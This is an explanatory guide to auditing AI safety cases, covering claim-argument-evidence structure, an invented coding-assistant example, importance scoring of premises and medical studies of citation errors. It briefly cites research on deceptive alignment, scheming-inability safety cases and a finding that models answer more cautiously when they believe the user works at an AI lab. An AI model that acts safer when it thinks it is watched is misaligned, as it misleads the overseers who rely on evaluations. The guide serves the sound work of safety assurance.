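# Auditing AI safety cases that rest on cited external work

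## Safety cases and the evidence they take from elsewhere

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, as do builders of military aircraft. Developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to write similar documents to justify training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public.

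A safety case usually depends partly on work done by others. It may take its estimate of a test's difficulty from the paper that introduced the test, or the pace of AI progress from someone else's forecast. If that outside work is wrong or misread, the conclusion can fail even if every experiment run for the safety case was sound. An auditor therefore has to find the outside claims that matter to the conclusion, check them against their sources and decide how far to trust them.

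### Claims, argument and evidence

The definition of a safety case that engineers cite most comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's safety rules for military systems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as requiring an argument about "a specific application in a specific operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope in which it holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. The system is presumed unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The developer must explain why the test results are sufficient, not just report them.

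Many authors lay out that explanation as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts (such as a test result), and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

Take an invented case. A developer wants to release Larch, a small coding assistant.

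- **Claim:** Larch cannot break into a company's network without expert help.
- **Evidence:** Larch solved 4 of the 50 exercises in a published hacking benchmark.
- **Argument:** the exercises are easier than real break-ins, and a model that fails at the easier task will fail at the harder one.

The developer ran the test, but the claim that the exercises are easier than real break-ins comes from the benchmark paper. This claim is a cited premise, meaning that the developer takes it as true in order to reach the conclusion and supports it only with a reference to work done outside the safety case. It is also load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion loses much or all of its support if the claim is false, because a low score on hard exercises is weak evidence about performance against easier targets.

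A warrant is the stated reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim. Here the warrant is that failure at the easier task predicts failure at the harder one. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or an inference. One defeater for this inference would be that the developer allowed Larch only one attempt per exercise.

### From nuclear power to AI

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. According to Habli and colleagues, the regulator stopped prescribing how to build a plant and instead set goals and required the operator to show that the plant met them. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Safety cases also became routine in defence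 and aviation. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links safety goals to the evidence for them.

Safety cases have a mixed record. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without robust evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider it effective, but this is opinion rather than a measured effect.

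*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to catastrophic risks from AI. Its simplest argument, which suits weaker models, is the inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. This argument depends on several premises. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists ways to cause the harm and designs proxy tasks that any such attack would require. The model must fail those tasks even after extra training on them, and that training must be good enough to bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Finally, the red team must be roughly as good as real users at thinking up attacks, which Clymer and colleagues single out as hard to justify.

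The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Much of what companies now publish is called a risk report. A risk report rates a danger, while a safety case argues that the system is safe enough, but both reach their conclusions from premises, so an auditor can treat them alike. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an outside one by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models and sets out part of its reasoning as numbered claims. Anthropic expects to issue such a report every three to six months. By the second report, in August, it had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low",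 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Companies and evaluators still mostly arrange reviews between themselves. METR (2026) examined one section of the February report, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that those four companies, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But Krywko wrote in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

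### The engineers' objection

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* of what they call alignment safety cases, the line of work that began with papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Both papers recommend safety cases partly because older industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this recommendation holds only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use.

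Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. In the older industries, engineers develop the safety case from the start of design until the system goes out of service. The AI versions usually begin with a finished model, and their authors argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. The argument that an aircraft is fit to fly depends on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only one part of it.

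Feakins and colleagues also find places where the reasoning that should connect evidence to a claim is missing. One published template for a cyber inability argument puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. The Larch example would have the same gap if it cited the score of 4 out of 50 with no warrant. They warn that this can lead to "paper safety", where the document merely serves as a rubber stamp for the system.

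Feakins and colleagues instead want developers to start with risk assessment, before training begins. Developers would identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm from each, and remove or reduce what they can. They would track this work in a hazard log, a running record of hazards and the actions taken against them. A named risk owner would then accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, under the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The safety argument would rest on those records. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument for two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Their sketch places controls before, during and after deployment.

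The complaint about timing probably goes too far if it means that AI developers could argue as aircraft makers do. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so they have to rely more on tests of behaviour. But developers choose the training data, and they can record how they tried to filter out material on weapons. The complaint about missing arguments holds for any technology.

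Even then, a safety case would rely on borrowed evidence. In the sketch by Feakins and colleagues, the evidence comes from published research on AI safety. A developer who followed their method would still need to show that each result was sound and applied to its own model.

### What developers borrow

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives a fair idea of the range. Besides the company's own model evaluations, its risk assessments draw on external research and data, literature reviews, market analyses, outside experts, experience with other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents. For decisions about capability thresholds, OpenAI may add evaluations by third parties. Buhl and colleagues, in their sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model, include a forecast as well. Each kind of work has a typical job:

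| Outside work | What a developer uses it to prove |
|---|---|
| Benchmark paper | A test measures the capability in question, and a low score means that the model lacks it |
| Third-party evaluation | People outside the company tested the model or its safeguards and reached a similar result |
| Expert opinion | A given capability is, or is not, enough to make serious harm likely |
| Forecast | The model will stay below the danger level until the next assessment |
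| Incident record | Certain harms have been rare so far, or a safeguard has worked in practice |
| Literature review | The list of threats is complete, or research as a whole supports a premise |

A developer that runs every test itself may still rely on outside work to interpret the results. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, consultation with experts determines the "red lines", the capabilities that the model must not have. The developer's evaluation shows only that the model falls short of these lines. If the experts set a line too high, even a flawless evaluation would support a false conclusion. The sketch also allows for one year of improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The accuracy of that allowance depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to set it.

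Reliance means accepting another party's work as evidence without redoing it. Developers cannot avoid it, and neither can auditors, who have no time to repeat every experiment in a reference list. But auditors can ask whether a particular piece of work is good enough to rely on.

### Four questions for a cited premise

The auditor checks whether the benchmark paper states that its exercises are easier than real break-ins. If the paper states only that they are easier than those in an earlier hacking contest, the developer has made a quotation error, which means attributing to a source a statement it does not support.

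The mistake may predate the safety case. The developer may have cited a review that cited a report that cited the paper. Such a series is called a citation chain, and it should end at the root source, the document that contains the original data or reasoning. In the history of safety cases, for example, Feakins and colleagues cite the Nimrod review, published in 2009, for the date of 1965. If that date mattered to an audit, the auditor would have to consult whatever source the review's author used.

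**Is the source right?** A safety case can quote a paper accurately and still repeat its error. For example, the paper may indeed say that the exercises are easier than real break-ins, because professional testers finished them in a quarter of the time. But if half of those testers had already practised on the same exercises, their times were too short and the comparison is unreliable. Peer review might catch a flaw like that, but an auditor in this field cannot assume that a source has been peer reviewed. None of the work on alignment safety cases that Feakins and colleagues cite had gone through formal peer review.

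**Does the result apply to this system?** Transfer is the step from a result in the tested setting to a claim about the system and setting in the safety case. The testers may have found the exercises easy because they could glance at screenshots of the target machine. Larch reads text well but screenshots badly, so it could fail those exercises and still do damage on a real network, where typed commands are enough.

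In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who they think they are talking to. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A test by a developer's own staff could therefore make a model look slightly safer than it is with the public.

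**Is the premise still true, and is it independent of the other support?** A premise can fail either check. Suppose the paper compared its exercises with the company networks of 2024, and a free tool has since automated half the steps of a break-in. The premise was true when the developer first used it but is now false. A validity period guards against this by limiting the time, or the range of changes, over which people may use a premise before they must check it again. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A calendar date alone is not always enough because, as Lee and colleagues note, many AI applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice.

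References that agree may not be independent. Suppose that Larch's developer also cites an evaluator's report and a survey of twelve security experts, and that both agree with the paper. If the evaluator copied the paper's difficulty ratings and the experts read the paper before they answered, the three references are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The auditor should write the answers in a traceability record, an entry that links a cited premise to its root source and shows who checked what and what they found. For the misread benchmark paper, the entry would include the passage about the hacking contest, the auditor's name and the finding that the paper does not support the premise.

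## Finding the premises that carry the conclusion

Tracing even one misread benchmark paper takes time, and a long safety case may contain more references than an auditor can trace, so the auditor starts by finding the cited premises that the conclusion depends on. These are hard to see in prose, because the one statement that would make the case fail if false may be in a subordinate clause, while ten pages of test results may make no difference to the conclusion. Reviewers of engineering safety cases have the same trouble and often have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

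### From prose to a graph

The standard includes short instructions for redrawing a written safety case as a graph. The reader highlights every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, works out which support which, and draws them as boxes joined by arrows. Each claim should have its own box and be written as a full sentence. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented coding assistant, allowed it one attempt at each benchmark exercise and now cites two more sources to show that one attempt was enough. A published study found that extra attempts barely raise the scores of similar models, and an outside evaluator's report also puts Larch's score at 4 out of 50 with ten attempts. The table lists the claims in the expanded argument.

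| Claim in the graph | Support that the developer offers |
|---|---|
| Larch cannot break into a company's network without expert help | The next three claims |
| Larch solved 4 of the 50 exercises, with one attempt at each | The developer's own test logs |
| **A.** The exercises are easier than real break-ins | Benchmark paper |
| One attempt at each exercise was enough | Either B or C |
| **B.** Extra attempts barely raise the scores of models like Larch | Published study |
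| **C.** Larch solves no more exercises with ten attempts | Evaluator's report |

The auditor marks A, B and C because each has only a reference beneath it. The graph should also record the word "either". In the standard's basic notation, every line of argument drawn beneath a claim is necessary, so an auditor using it has to note separately that B and C are alternatives.

### How the notations show outside work

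Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses a different shape for each part of an argument. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN users call a goal. A circle holds a "solution", which is only a reference to a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions the author has deliberately left unsupported, and the author's reasons for choosing a claim or an approach.

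The benchmark paper could appear in several of these shapes. As a solution, it is evidence for A. As context, it should only define something, such as what counts as a real break-in. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns against using context to show that a claim is true. The developer could also make A an assumption, which needs no evidence. Whichever shape the developer picked, the auditor should ask what would fail if the paper were wrong.

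Large safety cases consist of modules, which are separate arguments that refer to one another. An "away goal" repeats a claim that another module argues for. Anyone who uses an away goal also asserts that the two modules have compatible contexts. In the standard's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the supporting module covers only Monday to Friday, so the link between them is invalid no matter how good the weekday evidence is.

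A citation works much like an away goal, which is a claim that one module of a safety case relies on and another module supports. An engineer who writes a module is supposed to publish the conditions that go with each claim, but researchers rarely write papers with a later safety case in mind, so the auditor has to collect the conditions from the paper.

The other main notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the London firm Adelard. The example claims in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* range from the safety of a whole system during shutdown to "Unit testing is complete". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) builds a stricter method on CAE, in which each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the claims beneath a conclusion guarantee it rather than just make it likely. This usually requires an extra claim that states what must hold for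 the step to work. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a side-claim, and others call it a side-warrant. In the Larch argument, the warrant that failure at the easier task predicts failure at the harder one would become a side-claim.

In Assurance 2.0, a reference to an argument developed elsewhere takes on the assessment that the argument's main claim has already received (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). If nobody has assessed that claim, the reference counts as unsupported. This is a good default for a cited premise, since a reference shows only that a document exists.

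A reference attached directly to a claim also hides the reasoning that connects them. In one example from the GSN standard, the only support for the claim that a plant meets a requirement for defence in depth is "Plant design". A reader cannot tell which features of the design meet the requirement, or why they are enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, bring in evidence in two steps. The first supports a claim about "something measured", and the second uses that claim to support one about "something useful". Their earlier paper shows why this helps. Suppose an analyst claims that a system is reliable, based on a report that it passed a certain number of tests. Once the analyst writes down the measured fact separately, they can see that it is too weak, because almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if nobody counts the failures along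 the way. The analyst needs the stronger fact that the system passed that many tests in a row without a failure.

Premise A splits in the same way. Suppose professional testers in the benchmark paper's study finished the exercises in a quarter of the time that a real break-in takes them. The developer needs the claim that the exercises are easier for Larch than real break-ins are. That claim follows only with the side-claim that tasks that take people less time are also easier for a language model, which the developer's report never states. The side-claim may be false, and timing the testers more carefully would not settle whether it is.

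### A separate argument for each link

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) observed that safety cases mix an argument that the system is safe with an argument that readers should trust the first one. The result tends to ramble, and its weak points are easy to miss. The paper therefore limits the safety argument to claims about the system and its hazards, and moves the reasons to trust it into a separate confidence argument.

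Assurance claim points connect the two. A claim point is a small black rectangle on an arrow in the diagram, with a label that refers the reader to the reasons for trusting that arrow. The arrow can link a claim to the claims beneath it, to its context or to its evidence. Claim points became part of the GSN standard in its 2021 version.

In a confidence argument, the author gives grounds for believing the link, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge and explains why those gaps are tolerable. A gap can be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the gap has little effect on the rest of the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the second reason with an insulin pump. A fault in a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. But engineers also test and analyse the finished pump, which would reveal an error in the document, so the safety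 argument does not depend much on the word processor.

When the link leads to evidence, the author has to show that the evidence is trustworthy (free from flaws) and appropriate for this claim. Hawkins and colleagues separate the two because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and an author could otherwise neglect appropriateness. For the link between the benchmark paper and premise A, trustworthiness depends on how the researchers chose and timed their testers, and appropriateness depends on whether anything about Larch can be inferred from those times.

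If a developer has supplied no confidence arguments, the auditor can still use the same headings as a checklist. The separation also helps the auditor locate faults correctly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that reviewers easily challenge valid evidence when the fault is in the inference drawn from it. The benchmark paper may need no correction even if the safety case that cites it does.

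Hawkins and colleagues accept that writing a confidence argument for every link in a large safety case may be impractical. They would start with the links that matter most to reducing risk.

### Testing whether a premise is load-bearing

The simplest test is to delete a premise and see whether the conclusion still follows. The GSN standard has a similar procedure for a claim that a reviewer has defeated. The reviewer crosses out the claim and judges how much of the rest of the argument is affected. In one of the standard's examples, a claim has three supports, which could concern the product, the process of building it and its record in the field. When one of them is defeated, the claim still stands but is less well supported.

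If the auditor deletes A from the Larch argument, nothing connects the score of 4 out of 50 to real company networks, and the conclusion is no longer supported. If the auditor deletes only B, the evaluator's report still shows that one attempt was enough, and if the auditor deletes only C, the published study still shows it. Neither B nor C therefore seems necessary, but the conclusion loses its support if both are deleted. The auditor should therefore also delete each source in turn, along with every premise that depends on it.

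Under the strict rule in Assurance 2.0, a claim is unsupported if any claim directly beneath it is unsupported. This is useful for checking that an argument is complete, but it doesn't rank the gaps by how much they weaken the conclusion, which an auditor short of time also needs to know.

A number can help. The importance of a premise X is the difference that its truth makes to the conclusion:

importance of X = P(conclusion if X is true) − P(conclusion if X is false)

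Reliability engineers rank the parts of a machine by the same difference, which they call Birnbaum importance. In an audit, "conclusion" has to mean that this argument establishes the conclusion, not just that the conclusion is true. If A is false, the argument fails, but Larch may still be harmless.

Suppose that A has a probability of 0.95, that B and C each have a probability of 0.8, and that all three are independent. Treat the rest of the argument as certain. Then:

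- The chance that at least one of B and C is true is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96.
- The conclusion has a probability of 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912.
- If A is true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.96. If A is false, it has a probability of 0. The importance of A is 0.96.
- If B is true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.95. If B is false, everything depends on A and C, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The importance of B is 0.19, and so is that of C.

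Now suppose that the evaluator calculated the score from the published study's figures instead of giving Larch ten attempts. C is then true only if B is. In the simplest case, B and C are either both true or both false, so the conclusion needs both A and B, and its probability drops to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

| | B and C independent | B and C share a source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the conclusion | 0.912 | 0.76 |
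| Importance of A | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Importance of B | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Rise in the conclusion's probability if A proves true | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| Rise in the conclusion's probability if B proves true | 0.038 | 0.19 |

The study has gone from a minor support to the most important premise, though its probability is unchanged. An auditor who read only the reference list would have missed this, because the study and the report appear there as separate items.

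The last two rows of the table matter because importance doesn't account for how doubtful a premise is. An essential premise can be so well established that checking it wastes time. Multiplying a premise's importance by the probability that it is false gives the rise in the conclusion's probability if the premise turns out to be true. With independent sources, this rise is similar for A and B. With a shared source, confirming the study raises the conclusion's probability almost five times as much as confirming A does.

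*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar way for AI developers to decide which doubts to tackle first. Developers would consider how much a doubt could reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove correct and how much work it would take to resolve.

All the probabilities here are guesses, and the 0.95 for A partly assumes the trust in the benchmark paper that the audit is supposed to test. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because A stays more important than B or C as long as B and C are independent and each is more likely true than false. For unfinished arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using deliberately exaggerated figures, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, and varying them to see which changes have the largest effects. An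 auditor can do the same and ignore the final probability. A later section covers the harder problem of combining doubts into a figure worth reporting.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

Both tests work only on premises that are already in the graph. Some of the most important may be missing because the developer adopted them from a cited paper without noticing.

Suppose every exercise in the benchmark starts at a login page, because the benchmark assumes an attacker outside the company who has no passwords. The developer cites the paper only to show that the exercises are easier than real break-ins, but this comparison assumes the same kind of attacker. A criminal who has already tricked an employee into revealing a password can get past the login, where Larch usually fails, so a real break-in of that kind may be easier than the exercises. The safety case therefore depends on an assumption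 about attackers that appears only in the methods section of the cited paper.

To find such assumptions, the auditor can accept every stated premise and ask how the conclusion could still be false. In the GSN standard's example, someone argues that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the driver is travelling at 80 miles per hour. The premise is true, but the driver is on a private road. This is an undercutting defeater, which attacks the step from premise to conclusion. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim directly, as when an incident report contradicts the claim that a certain failure has never occurred. Undercutting defeaters reveal most unstated premises, because the missing premise is the one that would answer the doubt.

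Assurance 2.0 makes this search part of building the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues let anyone attach a doubt, even a vague feeling that something is missing, to any part of the argument. Until someone investigates the doubt, that part and everything above it, up to the main claim, count as unsupported. A doubt that proves unfounded can stay on record as a note for later reviewers. If the doubt proves correct, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or openly accept the problem as a small remaining risk.

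For Larch, the doubt would be that the attacker may already have a password. The developer could test Larch on exercises that start inside the network. It could also narrow the conclusion to attackers who start with no access, but the safety case would then be much less useful.

Users of eliminative argumentation list the reasons why the main claim could be false and try to refute each one. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to build assurance in stages. The approach makes people think about failure from the start, but the argument depends on the list being complete. An auditor should treat that completeness as another premise, especially if the developer copied the list from a published threat model.

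Developers are badly placed to do all this themselves. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias among the main weaknesses of current practice and expects a better process to help more than new notations or tools. Barrett and colleagues want outside reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and then criticised the other's work. The team found that Google DeepMind's case relied on several implicit theories, including one about which abilities an AI would need to cause severe harm.

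Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues for the opposite of the main claim. That team has the easier job, since a single strong defeater is enough. But they warn that a team working in complete isolation may produce objections unrelated to the original argument.

Engineers disagree about how far to push the search. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to become deductive eventually, because any gap could hide a safety flaw. The Safety-Critical Systems Club regards safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning the premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. In theory someone can always find another way to undercut such an argument, so the club tells reviewers to use judgement rather than pursue an unattainable ideal. Its advice is more realistic for AI, where much of the evidence comes from tests of behaviour. But the stricter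 standard is still useful for finding premises, since asking what would make a step deductive reveals the assumption about passwords.

### How severe harm changes the depth of checking

Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubt to remain. An auditor can stop when no credible doubt is left that would change the conclusion and someone has examined and knowingly accepted the remaining doubts. The amount of work this takes should depend on what happens if the conclusion is wrong.

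Older industries have formal scales for how much assurance a system needs. Safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4, and the design assurance levels for aircraft run from E up to A. The rules for aircraft software require independent review at the higher levels. Barrett and colleagues found no comparable standard for frontier AI in 2025, which left developers to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

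An auditor can assess risk as carmakers do, by combining the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and the chance of controlling it once it begins. The reviewers of the DeepMind case recommend that outsiders make this assessment themselves and compare it with the developer's. Outsiders who accepted the developer's view of the danger would in effect let the developer decide how closely they looked.

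If twenty employees use Larch on computers with no outside connection, the auditor might trace only premise A and the published study, and spend an afternoon looking for unstated assumptions. If the developer plans to let the public use Larch with full internet access, the auditor should trace every cited premise to its root source, have two people search for defeaters separately and commission a countercase. Bloomfield and Rushby allow weaker claims and less evidence at lower levels of danger, but do not let authors drop a claim that the reasoning needs. Likewise, a premise that the auditor had no time to check should stay in the graph, marked as unchecked.

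## Checking that the source supports the premise

After marking the premises that matter, the auditor reads the cited sources and compares them with what the safety case attributes to them. The best evidence on how often such checks find mistakes comes from medicine, where researchers have counted quotation errors since the 1980s.

### How often medical authors misquote

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that together checked 32,074 quotations in 22 medical fields. A quotation here is any statement that an author attributes to a source, verbatim or not. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these errors are major, affecting 8.0% of all quotations. The studies covered quotations published between 1984 and 2022, and the error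 rate did not change over that time.

In most of the studies, researchers draw references at random from a few journals, obtain the cited papers and judge whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. Often two people judge separately and then compare their judgements. They record a major error if the source does not support the statement at all, and a minor error if the statement is inaccurate but broadly right. De Lacey and colleagues, who published one of the first such studies in 1985, found examples of both. One author had written that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the cited sources did not mention the syndrome. Another had written of 42 patients, but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

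Many researchers also count secondary quotations as errors, where an author cites a paper, often a review article, that only repeats someone else's finding. Baethge and Jergas put these at 5.3% of quotations.

Two earlier reviews estimated total quotation error rates of 25.4% (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*) and 14.5% (Mogull, 2017, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*).

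| | Jergas and Baethge | Mogull | Baethge and Jergas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2015 | 2017 | 2025 |
| Studies combined | 28 | 15 | 46 |
| All errors | 25.4% | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Errors counted per hundred | Mostly references | Quotations | Quotations |
| Secondary quotations | Included if the original study did so | Excluded where possible | Included if the original study did so |

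Most of the difference comes from whether errors are divided by references or by quotations. In the studies where Mogull could count, authors cited each reference about 1.66 times on average. If an author cites a paper for three statements and gets one wrong, that is one error per reference but one error per three quotations. Mogull's 15 studies found 804 errors in 3,337 references, a ratio of 24.1%. Dividing those errors by an estimated 5,535 quotations gives 14.5%.

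Baethge and Jergas switched to counting quotations in 2025. When they recalculated the 28 studies from their earlier review this way, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, so the apparent improvement since 2015 comes from the change in counting method. The new figure may be too low, because they had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the studies, and those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest.

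Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) misquote the 2015 figure in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*. They write that 25.4% "of medical articles contained a quotation error", but 25.4% is the share of references that contained one. Jergas and Baethge estimated that an average article with 50 references has about six that are completely wrong, so the share of articles with at least one error is probably far above a quarter.

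### What these rates can say about AI safety documents

The medical studies mostly examined original research articles in peer-reviewed journals, and hardly any looked at reports published outside journals. A safety case is usually a company document, and it may cite preprints, blog posts and other companies' reports. We can't tell from the medical rates whether a safety case's authors are more careful than the average doctor because they know an auditor may read the sources, or less careful because they have a product to release.

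Misquotation seems to be common even among authors who have no obvious reason to mislead, and it also occurs outside medicine. In a study of 306 citations in ecology, 7.2% of the cited papers did not support the statement and another 11.1% were open to a different reading. Jergas and Baethge report this result, as do Hosseini, Eve and colleagues (2020) in *MyCites*.

If medicine's 8% rate of major citation errors held for a safety case with 20 cited premises, the auditor should expect to find 1.6 that the source does not support. Baethge and Jergas calculate that the rate in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 2% to 26%, or 0.4 to 5.2 unsupported premises out of 20, which is too wide a range to predict the number of errors in any one document. But at 8%, the chance of finding no major error in 60 citations is less than 1%, so an auditor who finds none should consider whether the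 check was too lenient.

The auditor also can't predict where the errors will be. Articles in prestigious journals had slightly fewer errors, but the link was weak, and most studies that looked for a connection between errors and the number of references found none.

The labels "major" and "minor" also need care. Mogull describes a paper that found no association between vitamin A in the blood and breast cancer, which a later author cited as showing no association with cancer in general. The medical studies class this as a minor error, but the same kind of error could invalidate the argument in a safety case. If a benchmark paper reports that models fail at one kind of cyberattack, and the developer cites it for cyberattacks in general, the paper's result may not cover the attacks that matter. An auditor should grade an error by how correcting the premise affects the conclusion.

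### How a misreading spreads

Studies that follow a single source often find much higher error rates. Hosseini and colleagues describe the case of Stang, who in 2010 published a criticism of a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. Stang and colleagues later examined 100 randomly chosen papers that cited the criticism, and 94 cited it in support of the scale. In another case, Glenton and Carlsen described the typical size of focus groups, but about half of the 205 papers that cited them treated the description as a recommendation and used it to justify their own sample size.

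These cases are not typical, because researchers tend to investigate a source after noticing that people misuse it. Jergas and Baethge left such studies out of their averages for that reason. But the cases show that errors can cluster around a popular source.

Hosseini and colleagues distinguish publishing a wrong citation, when someone first misreads the source, from circulating it, when others copy the mistake without reading the original. Jergas and Baethge mention an estimate from physics, based on how misprints in references spread, that authors copied 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the papers. They add that the estimate could be too high, because an author who copies a reference may still have read the paper.

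Journals do little to stop inaccurate citations from circulating. The editors of *Experimental Economics*, for example, announced that, with very rare exceptions, they would not publish corrections merely to fix them. An auditor therefore can't take the absence of a correction as a sign that a citation is accurate.

### A belief built from citations

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the whole literature on that belief. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. At least 200 journal articles presented this as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

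Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that addressed the belief, copied out the relevant statements and recorded the papers cited for each. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations, and it contained 220,553 citation paths (routes from one paper to another along citations) that supported the belief. Greenberg then used an algorithm similar to those that rank web pages for search engines to find the ten most authoritative papers. All ten endorsed the belief, but only four contained experimental data on it. Those four came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

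Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to experimental data and the six critical papers received 6%, an imbalance Greenberg calls citation bias.

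The bias was against the results rather than the people who produced them. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of those two received no further citations from the laboratory's researchers, who made 104 citations to other data on beta amyloid. Greenberg also simulated a network in which authors cited the critical papers wherever they had cited comparable supportive ones. In that simulation, five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

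The belief spread mainly through papers that contained no data on it, a process Greenberg calls amplification. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths rose 777-fold. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. The path count exaggerates the growth, because any paper that cites a review gains all the paths that lead on from that review. But a long reference list misleads readers in a similar way when they don't know that most of the references lead back to the same few experiments.

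Greenberg's third category is invention, in which authors use citations to create a fact. Greenberg found 27 papers claiming that beta amyloid builds up before any other damage appears in the muscle, with 37 citations to support the claim. Nine of the citations were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper contained nothing about the order of events. Others were to papers that offered the idea only as a hypothesis. One such paper said that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later author cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come first, although no new experiment had shown this.

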